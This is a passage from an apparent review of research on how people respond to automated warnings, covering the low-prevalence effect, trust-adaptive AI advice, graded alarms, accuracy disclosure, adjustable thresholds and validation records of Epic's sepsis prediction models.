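People also miss a larger share of the dangers they are looking for when those dangers are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In laboratory searches, the miss rate can climb from 10% to 30% or 40% when the experimenter changes only how often targets appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets appeared in 1% to 30% of displays with searches in which they appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items, d′, did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible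 comparisons had usable data.

Some of this shift is reasonable. The formula for β* implies that a person should require a likelihood ratio 99 times as high when the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, if the harms from misses and false alarms stay the same. The shift becomes a problem when a miss is so harmful that a low threshold is right even for a rare event.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect on working radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 specialists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal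 work.

The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test, so rarity was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though the rise may be due to chance. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If the difference in d′ is real, the radiologists did more than lower their threshold in the laboratory, and may also have searched more thoroughly.

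This matters for any warning that a person has to verify. In the chemical-plant experiments described earlier, a check always gave the right answer, but in practice the person often has to search a scan or a patient's chart. At a PPV of 5%, there is nothing to find 19 times out of 20. Lowering the threshold may therefore make people more likely to miss a real event when they check.

### Adapting the assistant to the user's trust

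If trust drifts too high or too low, an AI system might be able to compensate. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw a simulated assistant's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust from 0 to 10. One version of the assistant had calibrated confidence and was right 71% of the time. The other, used only by laypeople, was overconfident and was right 64% of the time.

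Trust on one problem predicted behaviour on the next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign levels of trust at random, so people who reported low trust may have differed in other ways, such as being surer of their own answers.

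The assistant then adapted, adding an explanation that supported its answer when trust was 4 or lower and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Compared with an assistant that never changed, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and the counter-explanations reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. People's final answers improved in both cases. Always showing supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

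The adaptation also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of correct advice, down from 65%, and when trust was high, they accepted 42% of wrong advice, down from 56%.

Some of the benefit may have come from the delay, since people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message before the advice saying the AI was thinking did not help. The comparisons are also weaker evidence than a fully randomised experiment would give, because they cover only moments of high or low trust, and the assistant's earlier behaviour affected who reached those moments.

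Using this method on a ward would be difficult. It depended on people reporting their trust after every problem, and attempts to estimate trust from their behaviour reached a correlation of only about 0.5. Srinivasan and Thomason also acknowledge that people in most workplaces cannot learn the right answer straight away. They weighted overreliance and underreliance equally, whereas a warning system for a deadly event should usually give more weight to preventing underreliance on its alarms.

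### Advice that exaggerates a rare danger

A system's advice can change what people believe about the base rate even when they reject the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 laypeople in the UK to diagnose 120 fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease that is very rare in Europe. The instructions described in words how common each disease was. The advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease for half of the patients, and from a model whose training data was about 90% dengue (class imbalance) for the other half. The researchers chose cases so that both models were right exactly half the time.

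When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, participants switched to the balanced model's answer 55% of the time, but to the unbalanced model's only 12% of the time. When their first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the unbalanced model and 58% with the balanced one. They seem to have noticed that the unbalanced model suggested dengue too often and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

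Yet as people worked through the unbalanced model's cases, they became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice on each case, whereas with the balanced model they became less likely to. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias reinforcing base-rate neglect, the human tendency to give too little weight to how common something is.

The drift is weaker evidence than the difference in switching, because the researchers decided to analyse changes over time only after registering their plan. Advice that is right half the time is also unusually poor for a choice among three diseases. Still, the result suggests that frequent warnings from a low threshold can have opposite effects on the same nurse, leading her to dismiss the alert but also to overestimate how common the disease is.

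### Checking less after a run of correct advice

Long experience with a good system can also lead people to check its advice too little, which researchers call complacency. Yang and colleagues' figures suggest how it might develop. Each correct suggestion added one or two points of trust, so a run of 20 could add 20 to 40 points if the gains did not shrink. In *Adjust for Trust*, people accepted the most wrong advice when their trust was 9 or 10. This account of how complacency develops is an inference from two short studies, neither of which followed people through hundreds of correct answers to see when they stopped checking.

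In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 people, none of them radiologists, each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. A message beside the image flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so it was right 67% of the time. People still relied on it too much. The experiment is evidence of overreliance but not of a gradual decline in checking, because an aid with that accuracy does not produce long runs of success. Earlier studies that the paper reviews found that people miss a cancer more often when an aid fails to mark it than when they have no aid.

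Checking less is often the right response to a system that rarely misses a problem. People go wrong when they conclude too much from a short run of correct answers. After 20 correct answers in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row, and both figures assume that someone would have noticed any error.

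### Whether training, feedback or stated error rates help

Some evidence suggests that telling people an aid's error rates at the start helps them judge how much to trust it. Sanchez describes two similar drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens. In the first, people underestimated how reliable an alarm was. In the second, the researchers told people roughly how reliable the alarm was and which errors to expect, and their trust roughly matched its actual reliability. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the briefing may not explain the whole improvement. Patterson and Kunar cite work in which describing an aid as more fallible reduced overreliance. But less certain wording does not always help. In their own experiments, people missed fewer cancers when the message read "Cancer Present" than when it read "Cancer Likely".

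Feedback can correct one kind of drift but worsen another. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, it helped people work out which algorithms were better. But in searches for rare targets, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that no target was present, which taught people to expect none. Exaggerated feedback about misses can reverse the effect, and in one mammography experiment it made people too ready to report cancer. A hospital that exaggerated feedback this way would also be misleading its staff about their error rates.

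Training with extra targets has had more success. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers and feedback raised the share of real Ts that the students found, whether the extra displays were grouped together or scattered among the others. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common. The benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled the added ones. Airports already use a similar method, mainly to train and monitor screeners, in which software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

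The benefit may come with more false alarms. These stayed below 2.2% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, but a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

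Changing the order of work may be simpler. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, when they searched the image themselves before seeing the aid's marks. This takes longer because every image needs a full human search, and ward staff cannot search every patient who has not triggered an alarm in the same way.

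None of these studies showed that a correction lasts. Yang and colleagues' sessions took about half an hour, as did Patterson and Kunar's, and the doctors in *Adjust for Trust* saw 30 cases. Lee and Moray's experiment ran longer, over three days. Evans and colleagues ran their test for nine months, but they measured the radiologists' misses and did not try to reduce them. None of their radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, so hospitals could use the same method to test whether a briefing or training session still makes a difference months later.

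## Experiments on graded warnings and adjustable thresholds

Training may not correct people's responses for long, so a designer may do better to change the warning itself. Suppose a sepsis model estimates a 30% risk for one patient. The screen could show a plain warning, a red one instead of an amber one, or the 30% figure. It could also show the share of the system's warnings that turn out to be true (5%) or the share of cases it catches (84%). The message could be a request for a nurse to look at the patient or an order to start antibiotics. The same model can produce all of these, so changing the format costs a hospital far less than improving the model.

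### Warnings with more than two levels

A graded warning, also called a likelihood alarm, has several levels, such as amber for a possible danger and red for a likely one. Research on it goes back to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988). In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) review that study and later ones, and report that people generally trust and follow the higher levels more than the lower ones.

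Grading warnings lets people ignore weak ones without also ignoring strong ones. In 10,000 cases, the earlier system, with a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 99, raises about 1,655 warnings, 84 of them true, which is a PPV of 5%. A second, stricter threshold would split these into 200 red warnings with a PPV of 22% and 1,455 amber ones with a PPV of 2.8%.

If people act on 60% of the plain warnings, they respond to about 50 of the 100 events and to 940 non-events. If they act on 90% of the red warnings and 30% of the amber ones, they respond to about 52 events and only 565 non-events. (These compliance figures are invented. The graded version catches fewer events than the plain one if people act on less than about 27% of the amber warnings.)

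Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested both formats in a simulated subway checkpoint. Eighteen graduate students looked for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained one. Six students had an aid that was right 70% of the time, six had one that was right 80% of the time, and six had one that was right 90% of the time. All of them knew the figure. Each student judged 100 images with a binary alarm, which showed "Danger" or "Safe", and 100 with a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for doubtful cases. Zhou's settings imply how often a bag with each message contained a forbidden item:

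| Message | 70% reliable aid | 80% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: Danger | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| Binary: Safe | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| Graded: Danger | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| Graded: Warning | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| Graded: Possible safe | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Graded: Safe | 9% | 5% | 2% |

The extra levels contained useful information. With the 90% aid, the binary alarm left 3 of the 30 forbidden items among 66 bags marked "Safe". The graded alarm put 2 of those 3 among 9 bags marked "Possible safe", where a student could have looked for them.

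Yet students with the most reliable aid did worse with the graded alarm than with the binary one. With the binary alarm, the combined sensitivity (d′) of student and aid rose with reliability, from about 1.8 to 2.4 to 2.8. With the graded alarm, it peaked at 80% reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below the 2.56 of the aid alone. Zhou suggests that ambiguous messages make people pay attention when an aid is mediocre, but confuse them when they could simply follow it.

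Six students per group is too few to establish this. The two formats differed significantly only at 90% reliability, and the rise and fall with the graded alarm could easily be due to chance. The drop is also oddly large. With the 90% aid, only 16 images in 100 had a doubtful message. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" and tossed a coin for the other 16 would have had a d′ of about 2.3. So the students must have overruled many of the clear messages too, or done worse than chance on the doubtful ones. Zhou reports only d′ for the pair, so it is unclear whether the loss came from misses or false alarms. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, although that was one of the outcomes under study.

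In a third format, the system hid the bags it classified as safe, and students rechecked only the rest. Students with the 70% aid called this unacceptable, because it would have let through 9 of every 30 forbidden items unseen. Students with the 90% aid rated it the most trustworthy of the three formats, although it would have let through 3 of every 30.

### Which accuracy figures to disclose

A warning can also come with figures about the system's past performance. Manufacturers usually quote the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate (the share of non-events that trigger no warning), so a nurse has to work out the PPV herself.

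Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of figure matters. Sixty students kept a drifting circle centred on one screen while looking for a person in four drone photographs on another. They could see only one screen at a time. An automated detector sounded an alert when it found someone, and 30% of the trials contained a person. Each student worked with a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and a better one (d′ of 3). One group learned each detector's PPV and NPV, another its overall share of correct answers, and the third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate. With the weaker detector, the results were:

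| Figures disclosed | Values | Silences left unchecked | Accuracy in finding people | Total score per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 84% | 86% | 11.0 |
| Overall share correct | 74% | 47% | 84% | 10.6 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 85% | 9.9 |

With the better detector, the shares of silences left unchecked were 91%, 80% and 60%. Across both detectors, the students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than the other two groups. None of the figures significantly changed how accurately students found people, how much they trusted the detector, or how often they reported a person without looking. Students who knew the NPV scored higher because they spent less time checking silences and kept the circle better centred.

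Du and colleagues treat more reliance as better and set the ideal share of unchecked silences equal to the NPV. This is the probability matching described earlier, and it is not ideal here either, because whether to check depends on the consequences of checking and not checking. The weaker detector had an NPV of 92%, so 8% of its silences hid a threat. In this experiment, checking one of those silences could gain at most about 0.4 of the 15 points available in a trial, so leaving them unchecked made sense. But if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a guard looking for bombs, the same 8% chance would be reason to check every silence.

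Earlier studies of disclosure had mixed results. Du and colleagues describe a friend-or-foe task in which knowing the PPV improved people's reliance on the aid, and a sonar task in which rings showing the likelihood of a target didn't help people tell targets from noise. They also cite evidence that people reason better with counts, such as "5 of every 100 warnings are true", than with probabilities.

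Some of the benefit may come only from learning sooner what experience would have taught anyway. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, compared people who received such figures with people who learned from the outcome of each trial, and found that the informed group adjusted its behaviour only slightly faster. But staff learn much more slowly on a ward than in a laboratory, so a stated PPV should help more with rare dangers than these experiments suggest, as long as somebody updates it whenever the threshold or the base rate changes.

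### The case for showing less

People may decide better with a yes-or-no message than with a full probability, even though the probability contains more information. In the loan experiment described earlier, Dreyfuss and Hoong found that specialists made the right decision in 68% of cases without AI, 70% when they saw the model's probability of repayment, and 74% when they saw only whether it was above 50%. They also decided about 7% faster with the yes-or-no message than with the probability. Always following the model would have been right in 82% of cases, because the specialists had no information that the model lacked.

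The specialists fell short because they gave too much weight to their own impression of the applicant. If the model put the chance of repayment at 51%, a sceptical specialist would usually overrule it. A specialist told only that the chance is "above 50%" can't tell a marginal case from a near-certain one, and so is more likely to follow the advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this calibrated coarsening. The threshold has to be close to the right one. Messages based on thresholds of 30% and 70% worked no better than no AI.

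The fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found no such advantage for showing less. First, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true, with the help of calibrated probabilities from the language model GPT-4o. They improved on the model when it was unsure, but would have done better by following it when it gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true. They also put in less effort when the model was sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true.

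Agarwal and colleagues traced the under-response to people's overconfidence in their own evidence. People gave roughly the right weight to the model's probabilities, but 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. If this holds for warnings, showing staff how often their own overrides are wrong may help more than assuring them that the system is accurate.

A second experiment, with about 2,000 new participants, compared five ways of dividing the work:

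| What people saw | Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assessment | People | 68.9% |
| Full probability | People | 72.3% |
| One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | People | 72.5% |
| No individual AI assessment | AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.7% |
| Full probability | AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.9% |

Three levels, similar to a traffic light, worked as well as the full probability. Disclosing more information reduced people's effort, but not enough to make hiding it worthwhile. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who made every decision with its help. The best policies involved people only when the model's confidence was low. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best such policy would be barely better than leaving every decision to the AI.

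The two experiments had different results partly because the participants differed in what they could add to the AI's advice. The loan specialists knew nothing that the model didn't, so a message that made them follow it was bound to help if the threshold was right. The fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o could not do in this experiment, and a probability near 50% showed them where searching was worthwhile. When Agarwal and colleagues changed the goal from accuracy to getting people to follow the AI, they also calculated that a binary message would work better.

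Neither result transfers directly to deadly dangers, because both experiments treated the two errors as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for action is a 1% risk. A patient with a 5% risk is well above it, even though an estimate of 5% looks like a confident all-clear. A hospital that let the system clear its "confident" cases would need a cut-off far below 1%. Pooling strong and weak cases under one warning may also backfire when most warnings are false. In the loan experiment, the strong cases made the weak ones more persuasive. But if nurses have stopped responding to an alert with a PPV of 5%, they will ignore the near-certain cases along with the doubtful ones.

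### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

The threshold rule needs calibrated probabilities, but calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful to the person reading it. A model that is right in 66% of cases and reports 66% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but people can't tell from that figure which answers to doubt. A second model with the same accuracy might report high confidence for nearly all its right answers and low confidence for nearly all its wrong ones, so people would know when to use their own judgement.

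In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) measured how much this ranking matters. They asked 110 people which of four colours was most common among moving dots. After answering, people saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

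| AI accuracy | Ranking score | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was wrong almost half the time, but it helped people more than the first three, which were right more often, because people knew when to ignore it. This works only if people have some knowledge of their own. Li and Steyvers show that when a person is guessing, ranking makes no difference, because the best policy is always to accept the AI's answer. A ranking score of 0.99 is also close to perfect, and the participants learned the right answer after every trial.

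Refitting the scores after training can repair calibration but usually doesn't change the order of the cases, so improving the ranking generally takes a better model or different training. A hospital should check both calibration and ranking before it pays for a graded display, because the colours add work without benefit if patients with red warnings have sepsis hardly more often than patients with amber ones.

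### Asking for attention or telling people what to do

A warning can indicate only that a decision needs a second look (an attention signal), or it can recommend an action (an action signal). Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in full games of chess played by about 300 people from 55 countries. In some games, players were alerted at critical moments that the position was important. In others, they were shown the best move at those moments, and in a third set they had no help.

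Players did better with either an attention signal, which only alerted them, or an action signal, which gave them the best move, than with no help. The action signal improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves. Poulidis and colleagues suggest that following the advice interrupted the players' own thinking and left them unprepared for the resulting position. Players who received only the attention signal slowed down, and their later moves improved as well. For experts, the attention signal gave over 70% of the benefit of the action signal, but weaker players gained less from it.

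Chess advice is almost always correct, so this experiment could not measure the harm from a wrong instruction. That harm is a strong reason to avoid instructions when a false alarm can kill. An attention signal, like the sepsis alert that only prompts a nurse to look again, makes a false alarm less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold. But it needs a person with the time and skill to investigate. Pilots seconds from a collision have neither the time nor the means to check, so the cockpit system described earlier tells them which way to fly.

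### Letting operators set the threshold

Many products let the user set the threshold. Gadala and colleagues mention a mammography aid with nine combinations of settings, and note that makers sell some adjustable systems without guidance on how to choose the settings. Adjustment is useful on a children's ward, for example. A heart rate that is normal for a baby would be alarming in a teenager, so using one threshold for every patient would cause far too many false alarms.

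People adjust thresholds too little, especially in response to the penalties for errors. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold for a fault detector in a simulated factory and let them change it after every 10 products. The share of faulty products was 15% or 85%, depending on the batch, and students lost 120 points for one type of error and 50 for the other. Swapping these penalties changed the likelihood ratio at the best threshold, β*, by a factor of 5.8, but the ratio at the students' thresholds changed by a factor of about 1.6.

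Some students could see the PPV and NPV that each setting would produce. They adjusted almost correctly to the share of faulty products and lost fewer points than students who saw no such figures. But they still nearly ignored the costs, and set the threshold as if they only wanted to be right as often as possible. This is a serious problem for deadly dangers, where the costs are the main reason to move the threshold at all. If people under-adjusted in the same proportion at a cost ratio of 99, they would choose a threshold that suits a ratio of about 3. (That is a long extrapolation from an experiment in which one error was only 2.4 times as bad as the other.)

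Botzer and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues in which people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, although their overall performance was close to that of people whose threshold was optimised automatically. In the loan experiment, many specialists asked for a threshold higher than the one that worked best.

Gadala and colleagues gave 47 people a simulated spell-checker with two settings, one of which flagged more words. Which setting worked better depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier passages, the more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30% for more able users. However, people were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them. Tailoring a threshold to the user may be worthwhile, but the choice should be based on measured performance rather than preference.

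Even if every operator's setting were defensible, mixing settings would waste some of the system's accuracy. Suppose half the nurses use the highest of the three thresholds in the earlier table, with a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, and the other half use the lowest, with rates of 98% and 56%. Together, they catch 71% of events and raise false alarms on 29% of non-events. A single threshold could catch the same 71% with a false-alarm rate of only 7.5%. The meaning of a warning also varies between nurses, since the same message has a PPV of 22% on one nurse's shift and 1.7% on another's.

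Settings may also drift. Staff see far more false alarms than misses, so a nurse may make the threshold a little stricter with each tiring shift. Botzer and colleagues and Gadala and colleagues each ran single sessions, which are too short to show this drift. A hospital could guard against it by letting staff adjust the threshold for each patient within fixed limits, recording every change, and restoring the standard setting when the patient leaves.

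### Matching the format to the job

The table shows where each format seems most useful. Its suggestions for rare dangers go beyond the direct evidence, because events made up at least 15% of cases in the experiments by Zhou, Du and colleagues and by Botzer and colleagues.

| Format | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Binary warning | People should respond nearly every time and have little evidence of their own | Once people start ignoring warnings, they ignore strong ones too |
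| Graded warning | A low threshold produces many weak warnings | People treat the lowest level as safe |
| Numerical probability | People have independent evidence and time to use it, and the model ranks cases well | People overrule it because they overrate their own evidence |
| Stated PPV and NPV | Events are too rare for people to learn the figures from experience | The figures go out of date, and an average hides differences between cases |
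| Call for attention | A skilled person can investigate, and a wrong action would do harm | Novices may not know what to look for |
| Instruction to act | There is no time to check, and the system is reliable | A false alarm leads straight to a harmful action |

Designers can combine these formats. For the system with a d′ of 2, a hospital could use red and amber warnings and print on each how often it is correct, about 1 in 5 times for red and 1 in 36 for amber. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even an amber warning is well worth acting on, but staff might easily think amber means they can wait. The amber message should therefore specify a quick task, such as repeating the patient's vital signs within the hour, which a nurse has time to do 36 times to find one case of sepsis.

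## Hospital alert records and staff surveys

Hospitals that run a sepsis model store its scores and alerts, and often record what staff did next. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these records cover real patients, working nurses and doctors, and sepsis at its true base rate. But hospitals rarely assign alerts at random, so it is harder to tell what difference an alert made.

### Epic's first sepsis model

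Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed the other 1,709. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

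Even the model's hits were less useful than they sound, because all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught received antibiotics in good time. An alert could have helped those 183 the most, and the model flagged 38 patients for each of them.

In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the Michigan hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of only about 0.5. On the normal-curve model, a threshold that halved the false-alarm rate would have cut the hit rate from 33% to about 20% and raised the PPV only from 12% to 14%.

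Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Later tests supported Michigan's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three independent studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. In one of the three studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

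The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by ordering them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a test by Kamran and colleagues in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before treatment began.

### The second version at four health systems

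Epic's second version, released in 2022, no longer has this problem to the same degree, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. As described earlier, they set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The results for the second version varied widely:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
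|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for a 60% hit rate | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time before sepsis | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |

A hospital cannot copy its threshold from another hospital. Michigan had to warn at a score of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37. The scores are not probabilities, and each site had retrained the model, so the same score can mean different things at different hospitals.

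The PPV is also a poor way to compare sites because it depends on the base rate. Oregon had the highest PPV, although its false-alarm rate was three times MetroHealth's. With MetroHealth's base rate, Oregon's PPV would have been about 8%.

The model seems to work best on patients who arrive at hospital with sepsis or develop it soon afterwards. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, while at Michigan and Oregon most began later. The test across different sepsis definitions found the same pattern within a single system, using 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A single threshold for the whole hospital will therefore give intensive-care staff worse advice than it gives emergency staff.

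Wong and colleagues excluded some sepsis patients from the 60% hit rate because, in the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back. The excluded patients, who met the criteria for sepsis before then, made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Staff had probably already recognised many of the excluded cases, since the definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics.

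Staff at the four health systems could see the alerts, which may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as a hit. (A later section covers this measurement problem.) Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version, which suggests that the effect was small. The Mass General Brigham test avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

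### Thresholds with a hidden cost ratio

In the Mass General Brigham test, a threshold score of 9 best balanced the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms on 19% of the other visits. It flagged about 42,000 visits in five and a half months, or roughly 250 a day across the nine hospitals. About one in nine of the flagged patients had sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

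Like any threshold, a balanced one implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. Giving the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight is optimal only when that ratio equals the odds against an event. Sepsis developed in 2.9% of visits, so a miss would have to be about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the balanced threshold was 18, which implies a ratio of only 9. The ratio was lower because sepsis was more common in these sicker patients, although nobody had decided that missing it mattered less for them.

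A fixed hit rate has the same flaw. Wong and colleagues used a 60% hit rate to compare sites, though they did not propose it as a clinical policy. Under the normal-curve model, that target implies that a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm at Michigan but about 8 times as bad in Oregon.

The error rates also depend on how sepsis is defined. The Mass General Brigham researchers applied three standard definitions to the same visits. They counted 5,832 cases under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, 2,366 under the one used for US hospital quality reporting, and 3,881 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. At balanced thresholds, the PPV was 11%, 7% and 6% respectively. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions could therefore both correctly report quite different error rates for the same alerts.

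### What counts as one alert

The choice of what to count can change a model's apparent performance even more. In the Boston study described at the start, Tuttle and colleagues used the same model, patients and threshold, but found a PPV of 14.5% when they counted each hospital stay once and about 4% when they counted every hourly prediction.

A simplified example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose a model flags seven patients, one of whom develops sepsis. That patient's score is above the threshold for the last two hours before sepsis begins, and the other six patients' scores each stay above it for eight hours. If each patient counts as one warning, one warning in seven is true, or 14%. If each hour above the threshold counts as a warning, 2 of the 50 warnings are true, or 4%, and there are 24 false warnings for every true one.

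The AUC, which measures how well the model discriminates, also differed greatly between the two methods. It was 0.86 per stay, which would usually count as excellent, but only 0.62 per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues explain that the per-stay method gives the model an unfair advantage. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it takes the highest score from the whole stay. A nurse can't use the scores this way because she doesn't yet know whether or when sepsis will begin. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of under 5 hours, compared with almost 7 days for patients with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

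Anyone counting every prediction must also decide how soon sepsis has to follow an alert for the alert to count as true. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that one alert in 69 was true when sepsis had to begin within 4 hours, one in 35 when the limit was 12 hours, and one in 8 when sepsis could begin at any time during the stay. An alert 13 hours before sepsis begins counts as a false alarm under the 12-hour limit, although it might be the most useful of all.

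Older figures for Epic's first model differ for the same reason. A PPV of 12% per stay means about 8 flagged patients for each true case. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, lists about 109 alerts per true case for the Michigan test of the same model. Quoting either number without its unit could make the model look more than ten times better or worse.

Whether to count per stay or per alert depends on how staff respond to an alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the count per stay is relevant. If every alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the count per alert is closer to what she needs to know, which is how often a call leads to a patient who is about to develop sepsis. The choice of unit also affects the threshold rule, which needs the probability of sepsis within the period when the response would help.

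Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it sounds, so that staff don't get repeated warnings about the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that muting for 8 hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the AUC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. The model raised most of its alerts soon after patients arrived, and an early false alert about a patient who later developed sepsis muted the alerts that would have come closer to onset.

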